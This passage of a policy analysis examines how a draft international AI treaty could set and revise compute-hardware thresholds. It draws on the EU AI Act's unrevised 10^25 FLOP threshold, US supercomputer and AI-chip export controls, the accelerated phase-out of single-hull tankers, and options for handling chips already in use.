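The testers would also have to consider more than what a model can do as delivered by its developer. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to build a model that can, or if somebody could modify it to do either. A fair test would therefore give the model further training, outside tools and plenty of running time. The body would also need to retest older models, because a new prompting method can make a model much better at a task it used to fail.

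### What the tests would miss

The tests would show only what approved methods can do, because runs in the monitored band may use only techniques on the Technical Body's whitelist. If the tests found that a dangerous model could be trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, that figure would be an upper bound on the compute needed. An evader could ignore the whitelist and, with a better method, might need only a tenth as much.

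There may also be few models to test, since American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each run in the band. Either government could limit the evidence by refusing approvals. The body could compensate by training its own models. A run at the draft's legal maximum costs around a million dollars, so at the same price per operation a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000, and an inspectorate could afford dozens a year. But to find out what an evader might achieve, its staff would have to try unapproved methods. The treaty restricts such research, and anyone planning to evade the treaty would want to steal the results.

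Hidden research is a harder problem. Barnett expects that governments unwilling to show inspectors their military data centres may also refuse access to classified research programmes. This is a problem even if no such programme exists, because a government can't easily prove that it doesn't have one.

The best clues to a secret project may come from people. According to the draft's commentary, the leading AI companies employ an estimated 5,000 or so technical staff, and many in the field think only a few hundred of them are critical to frontier work. The treaty would let officials interview researchers, keep track of where they work and protect informants. If a government recruited many of the best researchers for a secret project, somebody might notice. Barnett warns that this approach becomes much weaker once AI systems can do the research themselves, since a secret project would then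 need fewer people.

Even with good intelligence, the body may not know what threshold to choose. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that a secret programme has tripled efficiency in each of the past two years, and a 70% chance that progress has stopped. The right threshold is 1.8 H100-equivalents in the first case and 16 in the second. The probability-weighted average is 11.7, which is far too loose if the programme exists and needlessly strict if it doesn't. The experts would have to compare the harm from each mistake, and governments might reasonably disagree with their answer.

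Barnett's classification of the ways governments could lose control of AI gives a reason to lean towards the lower threshold. Under the classification, algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse, the spread of untracked hardware is difficult to reverse, and a government's refusal to accept inspections is reversible. On this view, a threshold that angers governments for a year does less lasting damage than one that lets somebody train a dangerous model. But the argument is limited because inspectors can't find every small cluster, and a government that leaves the treaty may then build one of the models the treaty was meant to prevent.

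The tests would be weakest against a completely new approach to AI. If it needed far less compute than present methods, its inventors could develop it on ordinary hardware and leave no trace in the monitored band. Letting a model work on a problem for longer can also raise its abilities without more training, but this is less worrying in this respect. Barnett notes that if dangerous results took a great deal of computing, only large clusters could produce them, and those would already be monitored.

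A series of reassuring test results is weak evidence that the threshold is safe. Barnett thinks governments may be unable to tell when they are about to pass a point of no return, and therefore recommends caution. An expert body could follow this advice by setting the threshold well below the smallest training run it is worried about, though the lower it sets the threshold, the more hardware owners who pose no danger the treaty would cover.

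### Changing what the threshold measures

A threshold can have a reasonable number but use the wrong measure. The MIRI draft at first counted only computing speed, treating memory as relevant to training but less important. The draft later added a memory test, because a limit on speed alone left too much room for evaders to combine small clusters.

A schedule or an index would not have revealed this flaw, because either could have divided the threshold of sixteen by three every year while still measuring only speed. Export officials have likewise had to change what they measure as well as the level at which controls begin.

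Using a better measure can also avoid the need to lower the threshold. Barnett suggests a memory limit might be enough to deal with training spread across many small clusters. If it weren't, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, but that would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. Owners whose chips have little memory for their speed would much prefer the memory limit.

The draft lets the Technical Body propose changes to technical definitions, so it could probably add a measure without a formal amendment. The emergency power is less clear because it refers to the "size" of covered clusters without specifying how to measure it. If the treaty turned out to use the wrong measure, the Director-General might have to argue that "size" includes memory. A treaty should state that the emergency power covers changing the measure as well as the threshold number.

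### The EU's unused power

The European Union already has a procedure for changing a compute threshold, the 10^25 FLOP above which its AI Act presumes systemic risk. This threshold applies to training compute, so changing it wouldn't bring hardware under new rules, but the institutional problem is similar.

Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it can adopt without passing a new law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the rule within a few months. The Commission can also change how it identifies risky models by adding benchmarks and other indicators.

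The article doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it and larger training runs are a reason to raise it, so the Commission would have to choose between two aims before it could calculate a new threshold.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the European Commission would brief governments in September on its plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

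The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The same note listed the criteria for systemic risk as a low priority, although better criteria might have made the compute threshold less important. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

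The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. That text includes the changes from the Digital Omnibus, a package that simplified parts of the law, and shows no changes to Article 51. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for the most advanced models.

The European Commission says developers must tell it when they know they are building one of these models, and that its AI Office has discussed compliance with them since 2025, so a lack of information doesn't explain the delay. A treaty body would want the same kind of confidential evidence.

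Staffing may be part of the explanation. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that about 77 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, or roughly two for each member of the unit. A higher threshold would reduce the unit's work, whereas a treaty body that lowered its hardware threshold would increase its own work and need money for more inspectors when it proposed the change.

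The EU also has a panel of independent scientists who can send the Commission a formal alert about a particular model, even one below the threshold. The Commission then decides whether to apply the stricter rules. A treaty could likewise have scientists give the warning and leave the decision to a political body. But the panel is new, and its members first met in person at their second regular meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

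The EU's experience suggests that a body with permission to revise a threshold can still be slow to do so. The Commission could act alone, had evidence and knew that the threshold was becoming outdated, yet at least a year of discussion passed without a change taking effect. Article 51(3) sets no date by which the Commission must decide, and the MIRI draft sets none for the Technical Body. A treaty could at least make delay visible by requiring the body to publish a decision every six months, with reasons, even if it decided to change nothing.

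### Who would control the experts?

Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body would depend heavily on the two governments whose hardware it most needs to watch. The Executive Council adopts the body's budget, and the Council's members pay for it. The Council also appoints the Director-General for four years, and can renew the appointment once or dismiss the Director-General. Since Council decisions need consensus, one government alone couldn't remove a Director-General who proposed an unwelcome threshold. But it could block a second term, which gives a Director-General who wants one a reason to avoid offending either government. A single, longer term would remove that incentive.

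Companies could also influence the body through its staff. The people best able to judge a new training method mostly work for AI developers, or did until recently, and some would own shares whose value depended on the rules. The body could require staff to sell those shares, but it would still need their expertise. Staff who joined to prevent a catastrophe may have the opposite bias and see every ambiguous result as a reason to tighten the rules. The draft's commentary warns that overzealous officials might impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit.

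Publishing the evidence would help outsiders detect both kinds of bias, but some of it has to stay secret. If the body published its tests, developers could train models to pass them. If it published the method behind an alarming result, evaders could copy it. The draft therefore limits what most governments learn about the tests, and the Technical Body may give them only a summary. The United States and China would receive all the information it collects or produces, though not the models themselves. The treaty could come to cover a Brazilian university's servers because of a test that neither the university nor its government was allowed to examine.

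Governments could accept some of this if they trusted the process. The body could publish its proposed threshold, the size of the smallest worrying training run and the margin it had added, while keeping the tests and training methods secret. Scientists chosen by countries outside the Council could check the full evidence under confidentiality rules. They would be useful even without a vote, because the body would find it hard to ignore a public statement that the evidence didn't support its threshold.

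The lack of consent is harder to fix, because most countries would have no vote on the threshold. They could send recommendations, which the Council may reject, and speak at the review conference. If the body lowered the threshold to match threefold yearly progress, it would be 0.6 H100-equivalents when that conference first met, and a government that had agreed to monitoring of university clusters would be registering single chips.

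A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but the draft requires it to give up or permanently disable all its covered clusters. Each reduction in the threshold adds to what a departing country would have to give up or disable, so the Technical Body and the two Council members could make leaving harder without asking the countries affected.

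## What happened when governments revised thresholds for exported computers?

No treaty body has yet had to revise a hardware threshold, but American officials have been revising one for exported computers since the 1980s. They required a licence to export any computer above a set speed, to keep powerful machines out of foreign weapons programmes while letting manufacturers sell ordinary ones. Officials had to keep raising the threshold because ordinary machines kept reaching it.

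### From 195 to 190,000

The United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, began coordinating their exports in 1984. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US Departments of Commerce and Defense, describes how the two governments at first kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced it with a threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a score that officials calculated from a computer's specifications.

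*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, gives the later limits. The figures below for 1996 onward apply to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, where military buyers had a lower limit until 2000.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Replaced the list of named machines |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Workstations had passed the old limit |
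| January 1996 | 7,000 | A study found slower machines too common to control |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Single chips were about to pass 2,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Rapid technical change |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Rapid technical change |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Buyers could link small computers together |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Industry expected common servers to reach this speed |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions from 1993, which raised the limit nearly a thousandfold in eight years. Growth in line with Moore's law would have raised it only 16-fold. Part of the difference probably reflects the end of the Cold War, which made officials more willing to allow sales. Officials also came to regard larger machines as ordinary. A single Intel Itanium processor scored about 6,500 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), while the 2002 limit matched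 a server with 32 of them.

For most of the 1990s, the limits rose later than industry wanted. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) warned that desktop computers would pass the existing supercomputer limit within the year, and that the number of sites to police would grow from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Officials kept setting fixed numerical limits, although the subpanel had suggested controlling only a fixed percentage of the most powerful machines, an early form of indexing. The subpanel also suggested letting controls expire after two to ten years, depending on the machine's price.

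In February 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics, a workstation maker, challenged President Clinton to lift the export limit because her company's products exceeded it. The limit rose a year later. Clinton's officials had wanted 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500.

Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least every twelve months. In their experience, the government put reviews off until "a great deal of contentious pressure builds up from industry". The next limit still went unchanged for three and a half years. By 1999, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), manufacturers were about to sell tens of thousands of computers that would have counted as high-performance in 1995.

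### When is a computer too common to control?

The 1996 limits drew on a test that Goodman and colleagues proposed. Under this test, a threshold is worth having only if some dangerous uses require a fast computer, some hostile country is capable of pursuing them, and governments can control who gets such a computer.

If all of this holds, there is a range of sensible limits. The bottom is the speed of the most powerful machine that governments can't control, either because sellers ship it everywhere or because a hostile country already has its own. The top is the speed needed for the least demanding dangerous use above that level. A limit below the range burdens sellers without stopping anyone, and a limit above it allows the export of machines that governments could have withheld. In mid-1995 the study put the bottom at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. It found one group of military uses starting at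 about 7,000 and another at about 10,000.

The range can close because its bottom rises and its top falls. Goodman and colleagues expected the bottom to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. They also noted that a given task needs less computing as algorithms improve, which lowers the top. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000. A follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), found the controls still workable but much weaker, because few important uses clearly met all three conditions.

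For an AI treaty, the bottom of the range is the largest cluster that inspectors can't reliably find, and the top is the smallest cluster that can train a dangerous model. Since inspectors may struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips, a threshold of sixteen chips is probably already below the bottom. It might still be useful, because Goodman and colleagues accept that a control can help by delaying a rival and raising its costs, though they expect this benefit to shrink quickly below the controllable level. A treaty that tracked chips from the factory could lower the bottom of the range. Export officials couldn't track personal computers this way, because dozens of firms made and sold them around the world.

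Deciding what counts as uncontrollable proved difficult. The study listed six relevant factors, including size, price and the number of units sold, but GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that it gave only vague cut-offs, such as that tracking might become difficult at 200 units or at several thousand. The study also didn't estimate what better tracking would cost. GAO also found that countries such as China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions. The study was largely about American machines leaking through resellers, so this finding doesn't refute it, but the finding left officials with little evidence for choosing one limit over another. They set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level the study called uncontrollable, and could not explain to GAO why.

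The National Academies subpanel had defined a commodity computer more exactly, as one that met six of eight criteria, and considered such computers not worth controlling. The criteria included worldwide production of a million units, a price below $25,000 and a volume under one cubic metre. An H100 easily meets the criteria for numbers and size, and its price of about $31,000 is below the 1991 limit once adjusted for inflation. Treaty members could agree on similar criteria in advance.

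### Giving reasons to Congress

In November 1997 Congress passed a defence law requiring the president to justify each new limit for the riskier countries. The president had to report whether foreign firms sold comparable computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect American security.

The law also required exporters to notify the government before selling a fast computer to these countries. The president could raise the speed threshold for notification only after a six-month wait, which Congress later cut to 60 days. Licence limits could rise at once, so the two thresholds diverged. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) records that the licence limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, while exporters had to keep reporting sales above 12,500 MTOPS until the following February.

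The official explanations were often thin. For the August 2000 increase, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) cites continuing technological advances in the computer industry. GAO's *Export Controls* could not assess the justification for the 1999 increase because nobody had defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". In December 2000 GAO criticised the president's reports for ignoring clusters, which are ordinary computers linked into one system. People had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. The president's next report discussed clusters, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that it still did not cover all the military uses or assess their effect on security.

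Industry pressure is easiest to see in the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports asked in a letter for a higher limit, and the president announced one about five months later. Industry representatives had told officials that servers with 32 Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies that the president's report named as makers and found that only Unisys was producing such a server.

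The old limit hardly restricted trade. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. Defense officials told GAO that the new limit was based on the market and their view of what they could control, not on military uses. Yet computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

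The State Department conceded that the president's report had gaps, but argued that clustering had made fast computers impossible to control. The Defense Department had concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster could not do the same work as a single high-performance machine. Developments soon supported the State Department's argument. By 2006 BIS was citing Chinese clusters of ordinary computers, some of them among the world's 500 fastest systems, as a reason for its next limit.

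The requirement to give reasons did not stop any of these increases. GAO found fault with the justifications for every change from 2000 to 2006, but the changes all took effect. If a treaty requires its expert body to publish reasons for a new threshold, it also needs to give someone the power to reject a poor explanation.

### Replacing the measure

Loosening the limit at industry's request took five months in 2001, but replacing MTOPS, the measure behind the limit, took more than a decade. Goodman and colleagues had warned in 1995 that MTOPS would become a poor way to tell which computers mattered, and GAO called it outdated in 2000. But the 1997 law referred to MTOPS by name, and the Commerce Department argued in 2002 that only a new statute could replace it. The government eventually replaced it without a new statute, by sending a report to Congress after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a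 group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, had agreed on a new formula in December 2005.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips could by then do quickly for video and sound, and so overstated their scientific power by as much as a factor of two. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. It multiplies that count by 0.9 for vector computers, a specialised design that officials considered more important for military work, and by 0.3 for other machines. With the limit at 0.75, a vector computer needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second and any other computer above 2.5 trillion.

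A measure that left out short numbers suited the simulations that worried officials at the time, but it would be a poor guide to AI chips, because AI training mostly uses short numbers. When BIS turned to those chips in 2022, it needed a measure that counted short numbers again.

Changing the measure can also loosen a limit without drawing much attention. GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006) could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75, because they had not recorded how they reached it. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions. Under the new limit, all but one could go to countries such as China and Russia with no licence or conditions.

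While rewriting the rule, BIS found that a passage on licensing procedure still used a level of 500 MTOPS from the mid-1990s, because officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it when they raised the main limit. A typical new desktop computer in 2004 was at least twelve times as fast. The MIRI draft has two figures for speed and one for memory, so it could have the same problem if somebody revised only one of them.

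International coordination added further delay. Wassenaar members agreed in December 2009 to raise the limit again, but the president's report did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) put the last of the changes agreed in December 2021 into effect in February 2023, except for some computer changes, which it held back longer. Both delays lasted about fourteen months. In that time, a treaty's hardware threshold would become 3.6 times too loose if progress were threefold a year, and 8 times too loose if it were sixfold.

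### Chips designed to fit under the limit

In October 2022 the US government began restricting AI chip exports to China based on the chips' technical specifications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for any chip that reached both a processing score of 4,800, calculated in the same way as TPP, and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* also describes the interconnect threshold.

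NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with a processing score of 4,992 and an interconnect speed of exactly 600. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese buyers the A800, an A100 with its interconnect slowed to 400. It later slowed the H100's interconnect to make the H800, which was exempt for that reason even though its processing score was more than three times the rule's threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train V3, the model it built R1 on.

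The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to restrict a chip. It also covered weaker chips if their performance density was high enough. According to Export Compliance Daily, these were chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. BIS explained that some chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

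NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, which put it just outside both descriptions. It had less than a sixth of the H100's processing speed, but its memory, whose speed the rule did not measure, was faster, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with about 3,350. Fast memory matters most for running a finished model, and developers also run models a great deal during reinforcement learning. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that the H20 would need a licence, and that summer it agreed to grant such licences.

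In January 2026 BIS added memory bandwidth to its criteria. It began reviewing applications for sales to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has a bandwidth of 4,800, qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, barely qualifies. The B200 exceeds both limits. This time BIS seems to have set the limits to fit chips that companies were already selling.

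The most recent moves, BIS's November rule on remote access to AI chips and the proposed ban on Blackwell sales, concern other things.

Designing to the limit is legal, so a treaty should expect it. Under a limit of sixteen H100-equivalents, many owners would build clusters of exactly that size, and drafters should choose a number they could accept if everyone did. In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips, so NVIDIA could avoid the requirement by reducing whichever was less valuable to it. Officials took a year to respond to the A800, the chip NVIDIA designed this way, and buyers could stock up in the meantime. The MIRI draft closes this gap by covering any cluster that exceeds its limit for either speed or memory, though owners could still improve anything the treaty doesn't measure.

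### Why hardware already in use is different

The export record is a better guide to loosening a threshold than to tightening one, because every change in the MTOPS limit from 1994 to 2002 raised it. An increase imposes no new requirements on people who already own a computer, and sometimes it frees them from inspection. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that American inspectors had a backlog of about 700 checks on computers in China in January 2002, but that some of those machines were no longer advanced enough to need checking.

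Computer makers also lobbied for higher limits, the direction most of the changes took, and officials could raise the limits without asking customers to give anything up. Chip owners would lobby just as hard against a treaty threshold that kept falling, while the people it protected would have no sales at stake and might hardly notice a delay in lowering it.

The 2022 and 2023 rules tightened the limits, but they applied to new sales, so Chinese companies kept the A800s and H800s they had already bought.

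American officials sometimes tried to recover computers already in use, but only those that had been exported illegally. In 1997 they got back a Sun Microsystems computer from a Chinese military research institute. They also demanded the return of 16 IBM computers that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained by evading the licence rules. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed only to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. A treaty that lowered its threshold would have to cover far more machines, and most of their owners would have bought them legally.

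## What happens to hardware people already own when the threshold falls?

Scher and colleagues mention that their threshold of 16 H100-equivalents could be lowered to eight. Suppose members make that change and also halve the memory limit, from 1,280 gigabytes to 640. A university laboratory with two standard servers, each holding eight H100s, has exactly 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The draft covers only clusters above its limits, so the laboratory had no duties under the treaty before the change. It now has twice the permitted amount without having bought anything.

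| Hardware in one place | Speed (H100-equivalents) | Memory (GB) | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-H100 server | 8 | 640 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Two eight-H100 servers | 16 | 1,280 | Not covered | Covered |
| One eight-H200 server | 8 | 1,128 | Not covered | Covered, on memory alone |
| Four B200s | 9.1 | 720 | Not covered | Covered |
| One eight-B200 server | 18.2 | 1,440 | Covered | Covered |

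NVIDIA lists the H200 at the same 16-bit speed as the H100 but with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. An owner of eight H200s would exactly meet the new speed limit but far exceed the 640-gigabyte memory limit, and could keep only four of them. Members could avoid this by halving only the speed limit, but they would lose some of the protection against training runs spread over many small sites.

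Owners would have to be careful about which speed they reported. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 at 16 bits. That is twice the figure in the draft because the advertised speed relies on sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU* lists the B200's speed as 2,250 trillion without sparsity and 4,500 trillion with it. For Rubin, however, NVIDIA gives the 16-bit speed without sparsity. A form that asked owners for the advertised speed would double the score of older chips but not Rubin's.

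The gap between Rubin's 8-bit and 16-bit scores would also matter more after the cut. A single Rubin chip's 8-bit TPP of 140,000 would exceed the halved limit of 126,592, but its 16-bit score, equivalent to four H100s, would not.

The cut doubles the time the largest unmonitored cluster needs to perform 10^24 operations, from two years to four. That offsets about seven and a half months of algorithmic progress at the threefold rate, or less than five months at the sixfold rate. Members would have to weigh this gain against what they ask of the laboratory.

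| Treatment of existing hardware | What the owner keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full grandfathering | The chips, on site and unmonitored | An evader could use them for as long as they work |
| Grace period | The same, until a deadline | Algorithms improve while everyone waits |
| Move to a monitored site | Title and remote use | Transport, space, power and loss of physical control |
| Compensated purchase | Money | Up to about $500,000 for this laboratory, at 2025 prices |
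| Destruction | Nothing, unless the government pays | The chips' useful work, permanently |

### Exempting old chips

Full grandfathering costs a government nothing at first and removes most owners' reasons to fight the lower threshold. The draft already exempts AI models made before the treaty, partly because developers have published many of them and no government could stop people from using the copies. That reason doesn't apply to hardware, because inspectors can collect chips.

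Scher and colleagues argue that the danger of grandfathering old chips depends on the absolute number left unmonitored, even if they soon become a tiny share of the world's stock. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose the exemption covers 1,000 laboratories with sixteen H100s each. Those 16,000 chips would be less than a thousandth of the world's frontier AI chips, but if somebody secretly brought them together, they could perform 10^24 operations in under 18 hours, ignoring losses from coordination.

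A better defence is that chips have short working lives, typically "only a few years" according to Scher and colleagues. Exempt hardware would then disappear without anyone confiscating it. But the surviving chips become more useful as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the share of exempt chips that must leave service annually to keep their combined training power from growing is:

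**1 − 1/g**

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Share of exempt chips that must retire each year |
|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 17% |
| 3-fold | 67% |
| 6-fold | 83% |
| 16-fold | 94% |

If chips last five years and the exempt stock contains an even mix of ages, about 20% retire annually. That is enough to offset algorithmic progress if restrictions on research have slowed it to 20% a year, but far too little if it continues near its past rate. Even the first row is somewhat optimistic, because a cluster that keeps working doesn't become weaker when others break down. The exemption would also give owners a reason to repair old chips they would otherwise have replaced.

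The case for grandfathering existing hardware depends on whether the treaty's restrictions on research work. If they do, members probably have little reason to lower the threshold, unless they set it too high at the start. But if the restrictions fail, an exemption protects the hardware that the lower threshold was meant to cover. A narrower exemption could forbid owners to sell the hardware or replace its parts, and could expire on a fixed date, but it would amount to a grace period with conditions.

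### Giving owners time

A grace period must be short compared with the period of progress that the cut offsets. If the draft's opening deadline of 120 days applied to the cut from 16 to 8, it would use up about half of the benefit at the threefold rate and 85% at the sixfold rate. The draft's appendix on finding chips has a slower timetable than its main text. The target is to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the smallest ones have two years. The laboratory is in that last group. After two years at the threefold rate, eight H100s could do what 72 could do at the start.

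Governments twice shortened the long grace period they had given single-hull oil tankers. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) required tankers to have double hulls, which reduce the risk of a spill when the outer hull breaks. It gave existing ships years to comply because, as IMO's *Tanker safety* explains, shipyards had too little capacity to convert them all without severely disrupting trade.

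The tanker *Erika* broke up off France in December 1999. IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers* records that member states agreed in April 2001 to phase out single-hull tankers faster, and that the new schedule took effect in September 2003. By then a second old tanker, the *Prestige*, had sunk off Spain. The European Union (2003) concluded that its earlier age limits had been too lenient. According to the European Parliament (2003), the EU immediately barred tankers more than 23 years old from its ports, and from October 2003 it banned single-hull ships from carrying heavy oil to or from those ports. It also required exhaustive inspections of tankers aged 15 or more.

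The IMO followed in December. Marine Link's *IMO Adopts Accelerated Single-Hull Tanker Phase-Out* (2003) reports that the IMO moved the final date for the oldest category of tankers from 2007 to 2005, and the date for the other two categories from 2015 to 2010. Some ships could stay in service longer if they passed a condition assessment. The change took effect in April 2005 through a tacit acceptance procedure that Meade (2003) mentions.

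The effect on owners was large. An analyst quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Single-hull phaseout accelerated in IMO compromise* (2004) expected 13% of the world's tanker fleet, or 29.6 million deadweight tons, to leave service in 2005. Before the first acceleration, Japan's transport ministry estimated that the proposals could create demand for 80 million tons of replacement tankers around 2008 or 2010, on top of 30 million in 2003. Marine Link expected freight rates to rise in the meantime, so oil shippers would bear some of the cost.

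This is good evidence that governments can take legally bought equipment out of service early, even when it is expensive and they have promised its owners more time. It also suggests that they need a disaster first. Even the quickest worldwide response took 29 months, from the sinking of the *Prestige* in November 2002 to the new rule taking effect. With threefold progress a year, an AI treaty's threshold would become about 14 times too loose in that time.

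Tankers were easier to police, too. A tanker carrying oil between countries has to enter ports, where officials can check its age and hull, while a server can stay in a basement. The oldest tankers were among the most dangerous and had the fewest years of work left, so age limits removed a lot of risk for each dollar that owners lost. An H100, by contrast, does the same arithmetic after five years as when new, and better algorithms let its owner do more with it.

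### Moving the chips to a monitored site

Scher and colleagues would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into a manageable number of secure sites. The laboratory would therefore have to send its servers away, but it would still own them and could log in from the campus to run permitted work.

For most users this seems the best of the five options. The chips keep working, inspectors can see what they do, and the owner can take them home if members later raise the threshold. Power shouldn't be a serious obstacle at this scale. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips of 1,000 such laboratories would need about 11 megawatts, plus cooling and other equipment. But somebody may have to build the space, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could make moving chips take longer than finding them. They suggest subsidising electricity to persuade owners to come forward.

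For some owners, losing physical control of their hardware would be more than an inconvenience. A hospital may have promised patients that their records will never leave the building, and engineers who study the chips themselves need to handle them. A company might fear that foreign inspectors would copy its work. The facility could give such owners locked rooms or extra supervision, but it couldn't restore full physical control.

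Inspectors might instead leave the chips on site and slow the connections between them. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model needs much faster links than running one, so slow cables would hinder training far more. But they wouldn't affect communication between chips inside one server, which goes through the server's own circuitry. An owner could also put the fast cables back after the inspector left, so this approach would work only with frequent visits or tamper-proof equipment.

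### Buying or destroying them

Owners who can't or won't use a shared site might sell their hardware to the government. In the United States, the government may have to pay them in any case, because the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids it to take private property for public use without just compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could consolidate hardware on that basis.

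How much the government owes owners depends on whether it takes their chips or restricts how they use them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that officials who make raisin growers hand over part of their crop must pay for it, just as they would for land. The same principle would apply to compulsory purchase of chips. A rule that only limits use faces a looser test, from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), under which courts weigh the owner's loss, reasonable expectations about the investment and the nature of the government's action. Forced relocation lies between the two, because the owner keeps title and remote use but someone else holds the machines. A published schedule of threshold cuts would probably weaken later claims, since people who bought chips after seeing it could hardly have expected to keep them at home indefinitely.

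The European Convention on Human Rights makes a similar distinction. A state that takes possessions outright must normally pay a sum reasonably related to their value, but it has more freedom to control how people use them. China's constitution requires compensation when the state expropriates private property, although Chinese courts can't strike down a statute that fails to provide it. The draft leaves payment to each government, so two owners of identical servers could receive very different amounts.

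The price would also depend on when the chips were valued. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the pace of Moore's law, the laboratory's chips would lose half their value in two years, even before a deduction for wear. Waiting would save taxpayers money, but the owner would receive half the original price and couldn't spend it on equally fast chips to keep in the building. Governments would have to use a valuation date from before they announced the cut, because the announcement would lower the price.

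Destroying the chips would end the risk from them, and the draft has a procedure for doing so. A broken chip counts as working until officials certify that it has been destroyed, so an owner can't report a server as scrap and repair it later. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price for this purpose. They also cite arms treaties that required large-scale destruction, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped dozens of capital ships. But those ships belonged to the governments that signed. Destroying a laboratory's working servers would waste hardware that could safely run existing models at a monitored site, and members couldn't reverse it if lowering the threshold turned out to be unnecessary.

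### New Zealand's firearms buyback

New Zealand has tried compulsory purchase of firearms on a large scale. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Parliament banned most semi-automatic firearms on 11 April, and owners had until 20 December to hand them in for payment, have them modified or apply for an exemption. In May 2020 the Office of the Auditor-General judged in its *Auditor-General's overview* that the police had managed the scheme well.

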